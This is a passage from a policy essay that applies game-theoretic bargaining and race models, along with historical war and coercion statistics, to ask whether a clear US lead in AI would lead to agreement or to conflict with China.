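But if the leader can hide the programme, it can concede the 40, reveal its new strength in the next period and concede only 20 more, keeping 340. Debs and Monteiro find that states may be tempted to do this, and that a rival aware of this temptation may attack without conclusive evidence. In the example, an honest leader would concede at most 60 in the first period, because it would prefer war to conceding more. The follower would reject even 60 and attack if it thought the chance of a secret programme was above about 22%. A higher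 offer would not reassure the follower, because only a leader with a secret programme would prefer making it to going to war.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that relies on this kind of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the others with AI, so none would try. Mazarr doubts it would work. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, and he does not think either side's intelligence about the other's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This would leave the two countries in the hidden case that Debs and Monteiro describe, each watching the other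 for signs of a breakthrough and likely to misread them.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because governments would share an understanding of the risks. Debs and Monteiro's result supports her if detecting a dangerous project early would deter it. But if neither government is willing to stop, transparency may just show the follower when it has to attack.

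### Promises, payments and shared control

Mazarr's alternative starts with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits trust is too low for these promises to solve the problem alone. He would therefore also have the United States invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, gather better intelligence about Chinese AI, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to develop in a thousand small steps, and at different speeds in different fields. In Powell's terms, he thinks the shift in power will be too slow to make war worthwhile. This view is partly a forecast about how quickly AI leads grow.

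His emphasis on resilience could help even if that forecast is wrong. If the leader disperses and protects its data centres so well that the follower's chance of winning now is 30% instead of 40%, an attack is worth only 110 to the follower, less than the 120 it can get from peace. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a similar approach instead of trying to win or slow the race. But the leader would have to finish the work before the follower became alarmed, or the follower might attack while the data centres were still exposed.

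The leader might also avoid a war by paying the follower in advance. In the four-period example, the follower fights because the leader has only 100 to give it before the shift. If the leader could add 30 from its savings, the follower would get 130 now and 20 later, as much as it could expect from a war. The leader would keep 250, which is more than the 230 it would get from fighting. An AI leader would find this harder, because most of what it has to share would come from systems that do not exist yet. It could pay with money, chips or concessions on other disputes, but these would be worth little more than a promise if the leader could take them back once it had superintelligence.

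The leader could also give up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) changes the standard model so that two states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as territory. It proves that with full information they never fight, no matter how large or fast the expected shift in power is. In the four-period example, the leader could hand over enough to keep the follower's chance at 25% instead of letting it fall to 10%. The leader would then pay the follower 85 now and 65 later, and would again keep 250. In AI this might mean sharing computing power, access to the best models or control of data centres.

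Chadefaux shows that states have often bargained over weapons and where to put them. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war by negotiating over missiles that would soon have been ready to use. In October 2002, India and Pakistan eased a crisis by withdrawing troops from their shared border. Withdrawing troops does not always prevent war, however. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered his troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, and Germany declared war four days later.

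The proof also has limits. Bargaining over power can fail when one state cares more about the future than the other, when a third state is involved, or when domestic politics gets in the way. If the United States gave chips to China, for example, China would also become stronger relative to Japan and India, and both might object.

Large, indivisible transfers can also prevent a settlement. Powell examined a model of Fearon's in which each concession of territory makes the receiving state stronger. The states do not fight as long as small concessions cause small changes in strength, but they may if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a large change. An AI leader could hand over chips in small batches, but not a finished frontier model, since anyone with a complete copy could use all of its abilities immediately.

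Sharing power works by reducing the lead, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes to use that lead to get the follower to negotiate.

### Restraint while the rival is still unsure

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could keep its AI advantage and still convince other countries that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. First, AI could make the United States so rich and powerful that a penalty that looks severe today would hardly matter to it later. Second, American leaders or their aims might change, so a rival could learn little from even a sincere promise about how the United States would later use overwhelming power.

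Breaking a public promise would embarrass a government, but in Patell and Guest's model this prevents a war only if the damage is at least as great as what an aggressive government would gain by using its advantage. They doubt it would be. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Spending money to show good faith works even less well, because an aggressive government would spend it too. It has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready.

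They see more promise in penalties that a rival or third country could impose. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. It would be hard to choose the right number of chips. The United States might also try to take them back by force, but it would then have to surprise the host and its victim at once.

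Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically cut the power to military data centres if the United States struck first. A rival would need to be sure that the Americans had not disabled these controls or built other weapons without them. Each side would also have an incentive to learn to fool the sensors. Patell and Guest say such ideas are far outside normal national security policy. The United States could begin other measures sooner, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, reducing the secrecy of weapons programmes and giving Congress more control over the use of force. They think none of these would be enough alone.

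Patell and Guest's case for restraint is strongest when the rival is unsure what will happen. The rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the Americans would use it to destroy an adversary's independence. It may also expect any advantage to be temporary. The United States would then need to lower the rival's fears only enough to make war unattractive. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a lasting decisive advantage and use it to destroy the rival's independence, Patell and Guest think none of their proposals would be likely to reassure it completely.

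The four-period example supports this conclusion, which is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to wait until the outcome is clear. Suppose the follower thinks its chance of winning is as likely to stay at 40% as to fall to 10%. On average it expects a 25% chance, and a deal is possible. As evidence of the leader's progress accumulates, the follower becomes more certain that its chance will fall to 10%. Once it thinks the probability of that fall is above two-thirds, it prefers to fight.

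But the uncertain follower would still insist on 150 of the 400, because it could get that much by fighting now. That is five times what it would accept if the shift were already over.

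## What race models say about seeing a rival's progress

Besides war, a race carries the danger that a team in a hurry may lose control of what it builds, and the damage could reach its rivals too. Researchers study this danger with a separate family of models. In most of them, the sides don't bargain. Each side decides how much risk to take to win, based on what it knows about who is ahead.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

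*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

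A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and both can see that one is ahead by 0.3. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3. To catch up, the follower would have to give up all its precautions, which would make a disaster certain if it won. If the leader were any more careful, the follower could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, the race is completely safe when the visible lead is 1, and a disaster is certain when the teams are visibly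 tied.

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or none. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the average chance of a disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows neither capability has an even chance of winning without cutting corners on safety, so it has a lot to lose by taking risks.

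With less enmity, the risk can be lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. If enmity (e) is one half and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the risk is 42% when teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, and 56% when they know only their own. The risk is still lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own.

These averages include both close races and races with long leads. In the first example, a quarter of the races have a lead of more than 1, and those are perfectly safe if both teams can see the lead, so all the danger in the 42% comes from closer races.

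The payoffs also show who would want an agreement. Suppose enmity (e) is 0.5 and the lead is 0.25, so the leader's safety level is 0.5. A binding agreement that both teams take full precautions would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.25 to 0.5. With a lead of 0.5, the leader would already take full precautions, so the agreement would change nothing. A larger lead therefore makes this kind of agreement less necessary, but that does not mean it is easier to reach. With full enmity, the follower never gains from the agreement, because it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

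### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It defines a race as decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly raises a state's chance of winning. When a race is extremely decisive, the model gives the same results as Armstrong's. When it is less decisive, a state that is behind may still win, and skimping on safety improves a state's chances less.

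In race models, two states that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut corners to win if they turn out to be close. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, the race is safer when both states can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A race in which neither state knows even its own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, but a state trying to build a new technology usually has some idea of its own ability.

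A race may become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and American spending rose steeply. If AI follows this pattern, openness between close rivals would be safest early on, when nobody is sure what works.

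Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a historical example of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to build missiles, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, revealed a close race. President Eisenhower made speed a priority in the American satellite programme only after Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

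These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The missile gap was also worse than ignorance, because the Air Force had a wrong estimate of Soviet missile numbers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the precedent Aschenbrenner cites, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think most states that could have built a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil, saw that they were too far behind to race and preferred help with peaceful nuclear technology. North Korea, which was much more hostile to the leading powers, built one anyway. China's rivalry with the United States is far more serious than Brazil's ever was, so the treaty may be a poor guide to how China would respond to a long American lead.

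Other models also suggest that the effect of a lead depends on enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if enmity is only moderate, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap makes a race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

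### What a lead does to the incentive to pause

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of development. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to reach AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss when AGI arrives.

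Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The gain from accelerating is 20 (0.25 × 80). If the shared loss is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared loss is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

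In this model, with a shared loss of 30, both countries would keep to the baseline if each could check that the other was doing the same. Governments may therefore need to see what their rivals are doing as well as how much progress they have made. Because the countries are identical, the model cannot show the effect of a lead.

In a version with many rounds, countries can sustain restraint more easily while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided steady development brings better returns in the meantime than racing. A country that accelerates early may then face a long period of retaliation before anyone wins. A leader that waits until its advantage is unmistakable could miss the rounds in which restraint was easiest.

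*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each chooses to sabotage the other. Repeated play, the prospect of AGI "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the situation less stable. Root finds an opening for cooperation on nonproliferation only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, not as a result of one side's advantage.

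Even the risk of a shared catastrophe may not stop states from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Racing makes sense for a state that expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway, because its own restraint would protect nobody.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives restraint more effect. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and the winner's superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. Whether they race then depends on how bad each state thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with a safe victory worth 1.

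Suppose the loser of the race gets nothing and capability is a fairly reliable guide to who will win. If two states are evenly matched and one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. It will pause too only if it thinks the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence would be at least 1.6 times the value of winning. Now suppose one state leads and would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused. If the follower pauses, the leader can raise its chance only to 98% by racing, so it would rather pause even if a disaster were no worse than losing. But if the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance from 10% to 33% by racing, so it will pause only if it puts the loss at 3.7 times the value of winning or more.

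| Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Loss at which leader will match a pause | Loss at which follower will match a pause | Loss at which a joint pause is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If two states both put the loss at 3, they can agree to pause when they are evenly matched, but with a 90% to 10% split, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

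A clear lead makes a pause easier to reach if both states are more afraid. If they put the loss at 5, evenly matched states pause only if they trust each other to pause. With the same loss and a 90% to 10% split, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too.

Sharing the benefits would make the follower less reluctant to pause. If the loser of a safe race got half as much as the winner, the follower with a 10% chance would pause at a loss of 1.3 instead of 3.7. This supports the part of Aschenbrenner's plan in which the leader shares the peaceful uses of superintelligence, as long as the follower believes the leader will share them.

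A pause in this model slows both states without stopping them, so one of them still wins. A follower might be more willing to accept a ban under which neither state wins.

Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is more attractive when capability is a less reliable guide to who will win. When they double this uncertainty, the loss needed for evenly matched states to pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. In their model, both states know exactly how long the lead is. Roussel and colleagues suspect that doubt about the lead would make a pause even more attractive, but they leave that for later work.

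### The case for a deal while the race is close

If doubt about who will win makes restraint more attractive, the best time to negotiate may be before either side has a clear lead. Goldstein and Salib (2025) made this argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an essay on the Institute for Law and AI's website, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the opponent has ten miles to go, but two runners who both start at the beginning should call off the race if they can.

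A change to the standard bargaining arithmetic produces the same result. Suppose two governments dispute a prize of 100, a war or race costs them nothing, and each values a share at the square root of its size. The whole prize is worth 10 to each government, and half of it is worth about 7. An even chance of the whole prize is worth only 5, so each government would much rather have a certain 50.

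At even odds, the contest is worth 5 to each government, the same as a guaranteed share of 25. Both would therefore rather accept any split that gives each of them between 25 and 75 than compete. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the contest is worth 9 to the leader, the same as a guaranteed share of 81, and 1 to the follower, the same as a guaranteed share of 1. Both then prefer a deal only if it gives the leader between 81 and 99.

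| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's possible shares: square-root values, no costs | Leader's possible shares: standard model, costs of 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 to 75 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 49 to 91 | 60 to 80 |
| 90% | 81 to 99 | 80 to 100 |
| 100% | 100 only | 90 to 100 |

If p is the leader's chance of winning, the range in the middle column is 200p(1 − p) wide, so it is widest at even odds and disappears when the result is certain. In the standard example, governments are neutral about risk and gain from a deal only by avoiding the costs of fighting, so their total gain doesn't depend on the odds. With square-root values and no costs, they gain by avoiding a gamble, so they gain less when one side is almost sure to win. A real AI race would probably involve both costs and risk aversion.

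Not knowing who will win is also different from disagreeing about it. The two runners at the start both know the odds are even. If two governments each put their own chance at 70%, each would want at least 49, and an even split would still barely satisfy both. If each put its chance at 80%, each would want at least 64, and no deal would be possible. The footrace therefore gives a reason not to wait for asymmetry, but Blainey's point about clarity still applies.

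States that lead in AI may be less cautious than the runners in race models. Goldstein and Salib accept that an AI race could have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. For example, a state whose AI was 5% better than its rival's might gain an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI was 10% better might gain 20%. But they argue that closely matched rivals gain the least from each step and can cancel out each other's investments.

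That is a good reason to spend less on a close race, but momentum could still prevent a deal. Suppose governments value a share at its square instead of its square root, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. At even odds, each would want at least 71% of the prize, so no split could satisfy both. At odds of 90% to 10%, they would want at least 95% and 32%, which is also impossible, though by a smaller margin. Whether a close race favours agreement therefore depends partly on whether leaders think half of the benefits of superintelligence would be nearly as good as all of them.

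Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-Chinese laboratory, with control and profits split equally, so that both countries would get the most powerful AI at the same time. Each government would then only need to be confident that no secret project had overtaken the joint one, without having to know about every other model.

### How the gap affects the terms

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study an exchange much like the one Aschenbrenner proposes, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when being ahead is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range. One plausible reason is that a leader barely ahead could lose its position by sharing, while one very far ahead has little need to trade for the follower's restraint.

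The gap could also affect how an agreement ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a limit on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI, and asks what should have to happen before the limit rises. Ideally, it would rise once AI was safe enough, but governments might argue endlessly about whether it was. A fixed date is easy to check and has plenty of precedents, but AI might still be dangerous on that date.

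Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of China's. With a larger gap, Finke expects the agreement to put more weight on whether the danger has passed and less on precedent and ease of checking. That expectation assumes the leading state cares most about reducing the risks. A state that cared more about its advantage could use the same influence to demand conditions that preserved that advantage.

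The members' lead over countries outside the agreement matters too. Finke recommends that a member give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, the members would still have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead.

### Ambiguity or haste

Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more transparent race, and her main worry is war. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI could be harder to judge, because a rival can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in private code and data. She asks for only partial openness, in which governments could see such things as published test results and how much computing power developers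 use. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues that unrestrained competition is itself the danger. He says companies are already cutting corners. In 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. This resembles Armstrong's model, in which each team reduces its precautions a little when the other does.

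Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long and dangerous period of uncertainty that going faster could shorten. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little of that period is left, and going faster would mainly reduce the time for safety work.

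The two models also deal with different disasters, war in Fearon's and accidents in Armstrong's. Kreps's published test results might make a war by miscalculation less likely, but they would also show close rivals exactly how close they were, which could encourage both to cut corners on safety. Neither model includes both disasters, so neither can show which effect would be larger.

Brundage wants governments to agree on minimum standards of safety and security and to check that everyone keeps to them. He would start with the chips and data centres needed for large training runs, which are expensive and hard to hide. Two rivals could in principle confirm that both were meeting the standards without learning who was ahead, but an inspector who counted the chips would also learn a good deal about who was ahead.

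## What statistics on wars and threats show about clear superiority

No AI race has finished, so nobody can count how often a clear lead produced an agreement. The most comparable records cover two centuries of wars, border clashes and ultimatums. They include many very unequal opponents, but almost no direct evidence of what each side believed about the other.

### Do unequal states fight less?

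War is rare, and *The Determinants of War in International Relations* (Lopez and Johnson, 2017) puts the rate at about one in 14,000 pairs of states per year. A world of 170 states has about that many pairs, so roughly one pair would go to war each year. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war if it involves sustained combat between organised forces and kills at least 1,000 people in battle within 12 months. Many also study militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another without starting a war.

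Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. When he looked at one condition at a time, states of roughly equal power were more likely to fight. When he considered several conditions together, an overwhelming difference in power still made war less likely, but it ranked fifth in importance. The conditions that mattered more were, in order, a shared border, no alliance, no advanced economy and no democracy.

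Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, also links equality to war. It predicts that great powers are most likely to fight when a challenger catches up with the dominant state. Data on the great powers from 1648 to 1815 strongly support this when each side's strength includes that of its allies. But a challenger that has just caught up is usually still rising, so a commitment problem could have caused these wars even if each side knew exactly how strong the other was.

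Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argues, more in line with Blainey, that states know least about each other's limits when they are nearly equal, and that this makes disputes more likely. A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. If each side appears to have a strength of 100 but one secretly has 120, its rival's true chance is about 45% instead of 50%. If the rival has a strength of 1,000, the same secret lowers its chance only from about 91% to 89%. A large asymmetry would then also be a clear one, because no plausible hidden strength could change the likely winner.

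That calculation assumes that visible strength decides the war. Most of this research measures strength with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The index leaves out the quality of weapons and nuclear arsenals. It rated China well above the United States for 2007, though few governments would have expected China to win a war between them. Data on military spending are also missing for about 14% of the yearly entries from 1816 to 2001, and governments often have reasons to hide the true figure.

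Even a perfect index of resources would measure how unequal two states are, but not whether their leaders agree about who is stronger. Two leaders can read the same steel figures and expect a war to turn out differently. So a finding that unequal states fight less is consistent with Blainey's theory, but it doesn't show that agreement about strength is the reason.

The finding may also be a by-product of geography. In *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, Gibler (2017) points out that states tend to emerge in regional clusters and then develop in similar ways. Neighbours therefore often have similar capabilities, and they also have the most to fight about. When Gibler accounts for the conditions in which states emerged, using any of several measures, the link between equality and militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears. He also finds no link between equality and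 war in that period.

Gibler also shows that differences in capability between states change little over time. Most of the evidence therefore compares pairs that were always unequal with pairs that were always similar. A country that pulls far ahead of its rival within a few years, as Aschenbrenner expects the United States to do, would be unusual in these data.

Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, comes closer to that situation. He compares states to bodies with gravity. The larger and closer they are, the more likely they are to come into conflict, because powerful countries have more ability and more reason to fight. In his results, unequal pairs appear less prone to conflict than equal pairs with the same combined power. But if one country in a pair grows more powerful while the other stays the same, the risk of conflict rises, because the increase in combined power raises the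 risk more than the added inequality lowers it.

Hegre's result complicates the use of evidence that unequal pairs of states are more peaceful to support an AI lead. A state that builds much better AI than its rival gains absolute as well as relative power, so it might find more ways to act against its rival and more interests to defend against it. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) finds that scholars still have no consensus on whether equality or preponderance is more likely to cause disputes.

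### Does mutual optimism lead to conflict?

To test Blainey's theory directly, researchers need to know what each government thought before the crisis, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards without reasoning backwards from the fact that a war happened. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub got around this problem in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016) by using secret alliances, which only the members knew about at the time but historians can now read about.

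Suppose two states each have a strength of 10, and each has a secret ally with a strength of 5. Each compares its own 15 with its rival's apparent 10 and puts its chance of winning at 60%. Their estimates add up to 120%, which is mutual optimism. Bas and Schub calculated such totals for pairs of states from the standard capability index and alliance records, allowing for secret allies that each state might suspect the other had. They then checked whether pairs with higher totals were more likely to start a militarized dispute.

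In the main model, mutual optimism raised the chance of a dispute from 2.7% to 4.3%, after allowing for the states' relative power, distance, type of government and existing alliances. When Bas and Schub looked at how optimistic the two sides were, an increase in the total from 80% to 130% raised the chance from 2.6% to 3.1%. These are relative increases of about 60% and 20%. In both cases, the great majority of optimistic pairs still had no dispute.

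The true effect could be larger, since some secret alliances probably never came to light, or smaller, since states may look for secret allies when they already expect trouble. Bas and Schub's totals are what a leader could have calculated from the index, and no one knows how many leaders reasoned this way. Still, this is better evidence for Blainey than the studies of equality, because it measures a difference in what the two sides knew.

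Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and 1909, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina and Serbia objected. The two countries' different expectations about whether Germany would get involved made the crisis worse. After Germany made clear that it supported Austria-Hungary, Russia and then Serbia gave way, and the crisis ended without a war. But the settlement humiliated Russia, and in 1914 Russia did not back down.

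A government can sometimes correct a rival's optimism without a crisis. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives examples of leaders who gave up little by proving their strength. During difficult negotiations in 1887, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. Bismarck could do this safely because the alliance was just as strong after the Russians knew about it. An AI laboratory would risk more by revealing a new method, since a rival could copy it.

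### Do wars end when battles show who is stronger?

Blainey's theory implies that wars end as fighting removes disagreement about strength. In *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), the political scientist Alex Weisiger found support for part of this. Wars were more likely to end in a settlement after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when they had recently done badly in battle.

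This pattern fits Blainey's theory, but battles also use up soldiers and equipment, as in Filson and Werner's model. A government that concedes after a defeat may have learned that it was always weaker than it thought, or it may have become weaker, and we can't tell which from the length of the war.

Some governments have refused to settle even after clear defeats on the battlefield. The political scientist Dan Reiter studied such cases in *How Wars End* (2009). In late May 1940, the British war cabinet discussed whether to explore peace terms through Italy. The German army had broken through in France, and much of the British army was trapped near Dunkirk. Reiter attributes Britain's decision to fight on largely to the belief that Hitler would not keep any agreement. There was good evidence for this belief, since Hitler had broken the Munich agreement the year before. The Soviet Union also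 fought on after enormous defeats in 1941, having just seen Germany break a non-aggression pact.

Suppose a losing state thinks it has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and further fighting would do it damage worth 5. Fighting on is then worth 15, so the state would accept an offer of 40 if it trusted the winner to keep the deal. But if it thinks there is a 70% chance that the winner will later take everything, the offer is worth only 12, and it keeps fighting. The war can therefore continue even when both sides agree that the losing state has a 20% chance of winning.

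A state that fears a broken promise may still have to accept the terms if it has almost no chance of winning, because fighting on would be worse. If the state's chance of winning in the example were 10% instead of 20%, fighting would be worth 5, and it would accept the offer despite its doubts. A larger and clearer lead could therefore produce an agreement even with a leader nobody trusts, as long as the follower has no better alternative. But the agreement would give the follower very little protection.

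### Do weak states give in to strong ones?

Aschenbrenner's proposal resembles an ultimatum as well as a peace treaty, because it asks a weaker rival to change course before any fighting. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 compellent threats, in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The paper counts a threat as successful only if the target complied in full, and 87 of the 210 (41%) succeeded.

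States usually made these threats against weaker opponents. In 163 cases the challenger spent more on its military than the target, but those threats succeeded much less often than the rest. Threats by nuclear powers against states without nuclear weapons succeeded even less often.

| Challenger | Threats | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
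| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

These figures are very different from what we would expect if clear superiority made agreement easier. Only six threats by a nuclear power against a non-nuclear state succeeded. The challenger plausibly invoked its nuclear weapons in only one of them, the Soviet threat to France during the Suez crisis of 1956. The others included the American threat that helped remove the Trujillo regime from the Dominican Republic in 1961, and Soviet demands on Czechoslovakia in 1968.

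The nuclear comparison is partly a comparison between periods, because nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945 and so every threat of the 1920s and 1930s falls in the group without a nuclear advantage. That group includes the campaigns of Germany and Japan in the late 1930s, when threats were more common than at any other time in the data. Sechser also notes a conflicting 2009 finding by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal that states with nuclear superiority tended to win crises more often than others.

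Shows of force succeeded much more often than quiet threats. Mobilising may have made those threats more believable. Countries may also mobilise only over demands they care about, in which case mobilisation would reflect their determination as well as demonstrate it. Either way, the figures suggest that targets consider what a challenger seems willing to do as well as how strong it is.

### The concessions nobody recorded

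A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that, taken at face value, such figures would make military weakness an asset in diplomacy. The usual explanation for such a strange result is a selection effect, in which the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those left out. A weak state may concede to a much stronger neighbour before the neighbour makes any threat, so the strong state has to threaten only the countries most determined to resist.

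Suppose a strong state and a weak state each have 100 disputes with other countries. In 70 of the strong state's disputes, the other side gives way without being threatened. The strong state issues threats in the remaining 30, and 11 of them work. The weak state gets its way without a threat in only 10 disputes. It makes threats in 20 others where it has a special advantage, and 12 of those work. A researcher who studies only the threats finds success rates of 37% for the strong state and 60% for the weak one, close to the figures in the table. But the strong state has got its way in 81 disputes and the weak state in only 22.

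Sechser's data are less vulnerable to this problem than some other datasets. Standard lists of disputes and crises may miss a threat if the target gives in at once, because there is then no fighting or heightened danger of war to record. Sechser set out to include such cases. But he left out threats without an explicit demand, because he wanted only cases in which both sides knew what the challenger was asking for, so his data omit countries that concede to avoid receiving a demand. He does not present his simple comparisons as proof of causation, and says other scholars would need fuller statistical models to test for it.

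Selection cannot easily explain all the failures that remain after the easy cases drop out, however. A strong state that knew which countries would resist could ask them for less, or for nothing. *Coercion, Survival, and War* makes this point about the United States, which in theory should threaten a weaker state only when it expects the threat to work. In practice, American policymakers have sometimes made demands so severe that accepting them would have endangered the weaker state's survival.

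Some strong states may have wanted their demands to be rejected. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary made demands it hoped Serbia would reject, to justify a war. Some scholars think the United States planned to invade Iraq in 2003 whatever Saddam Hussein did. Sechser keeps such cases because the target could not know at the time that the demand was insincere. A state confident of winning can risk making such demands, which is another reason strong states' threats might fail more often. The possibility of insincere demands would also give a follower in AI a reason to wonder whether the leader's offer was sincere.

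### Why a much weaker state might resist

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers an explanation based on reputation. A state that gives in to a threat may show that it can be frightened into giving in again. The challenger could compensate it by asking for less or offering something in return, and then even a state worried about its reputation would agree. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to compensate the target too little because they underestimate how much it would lose by giving in.

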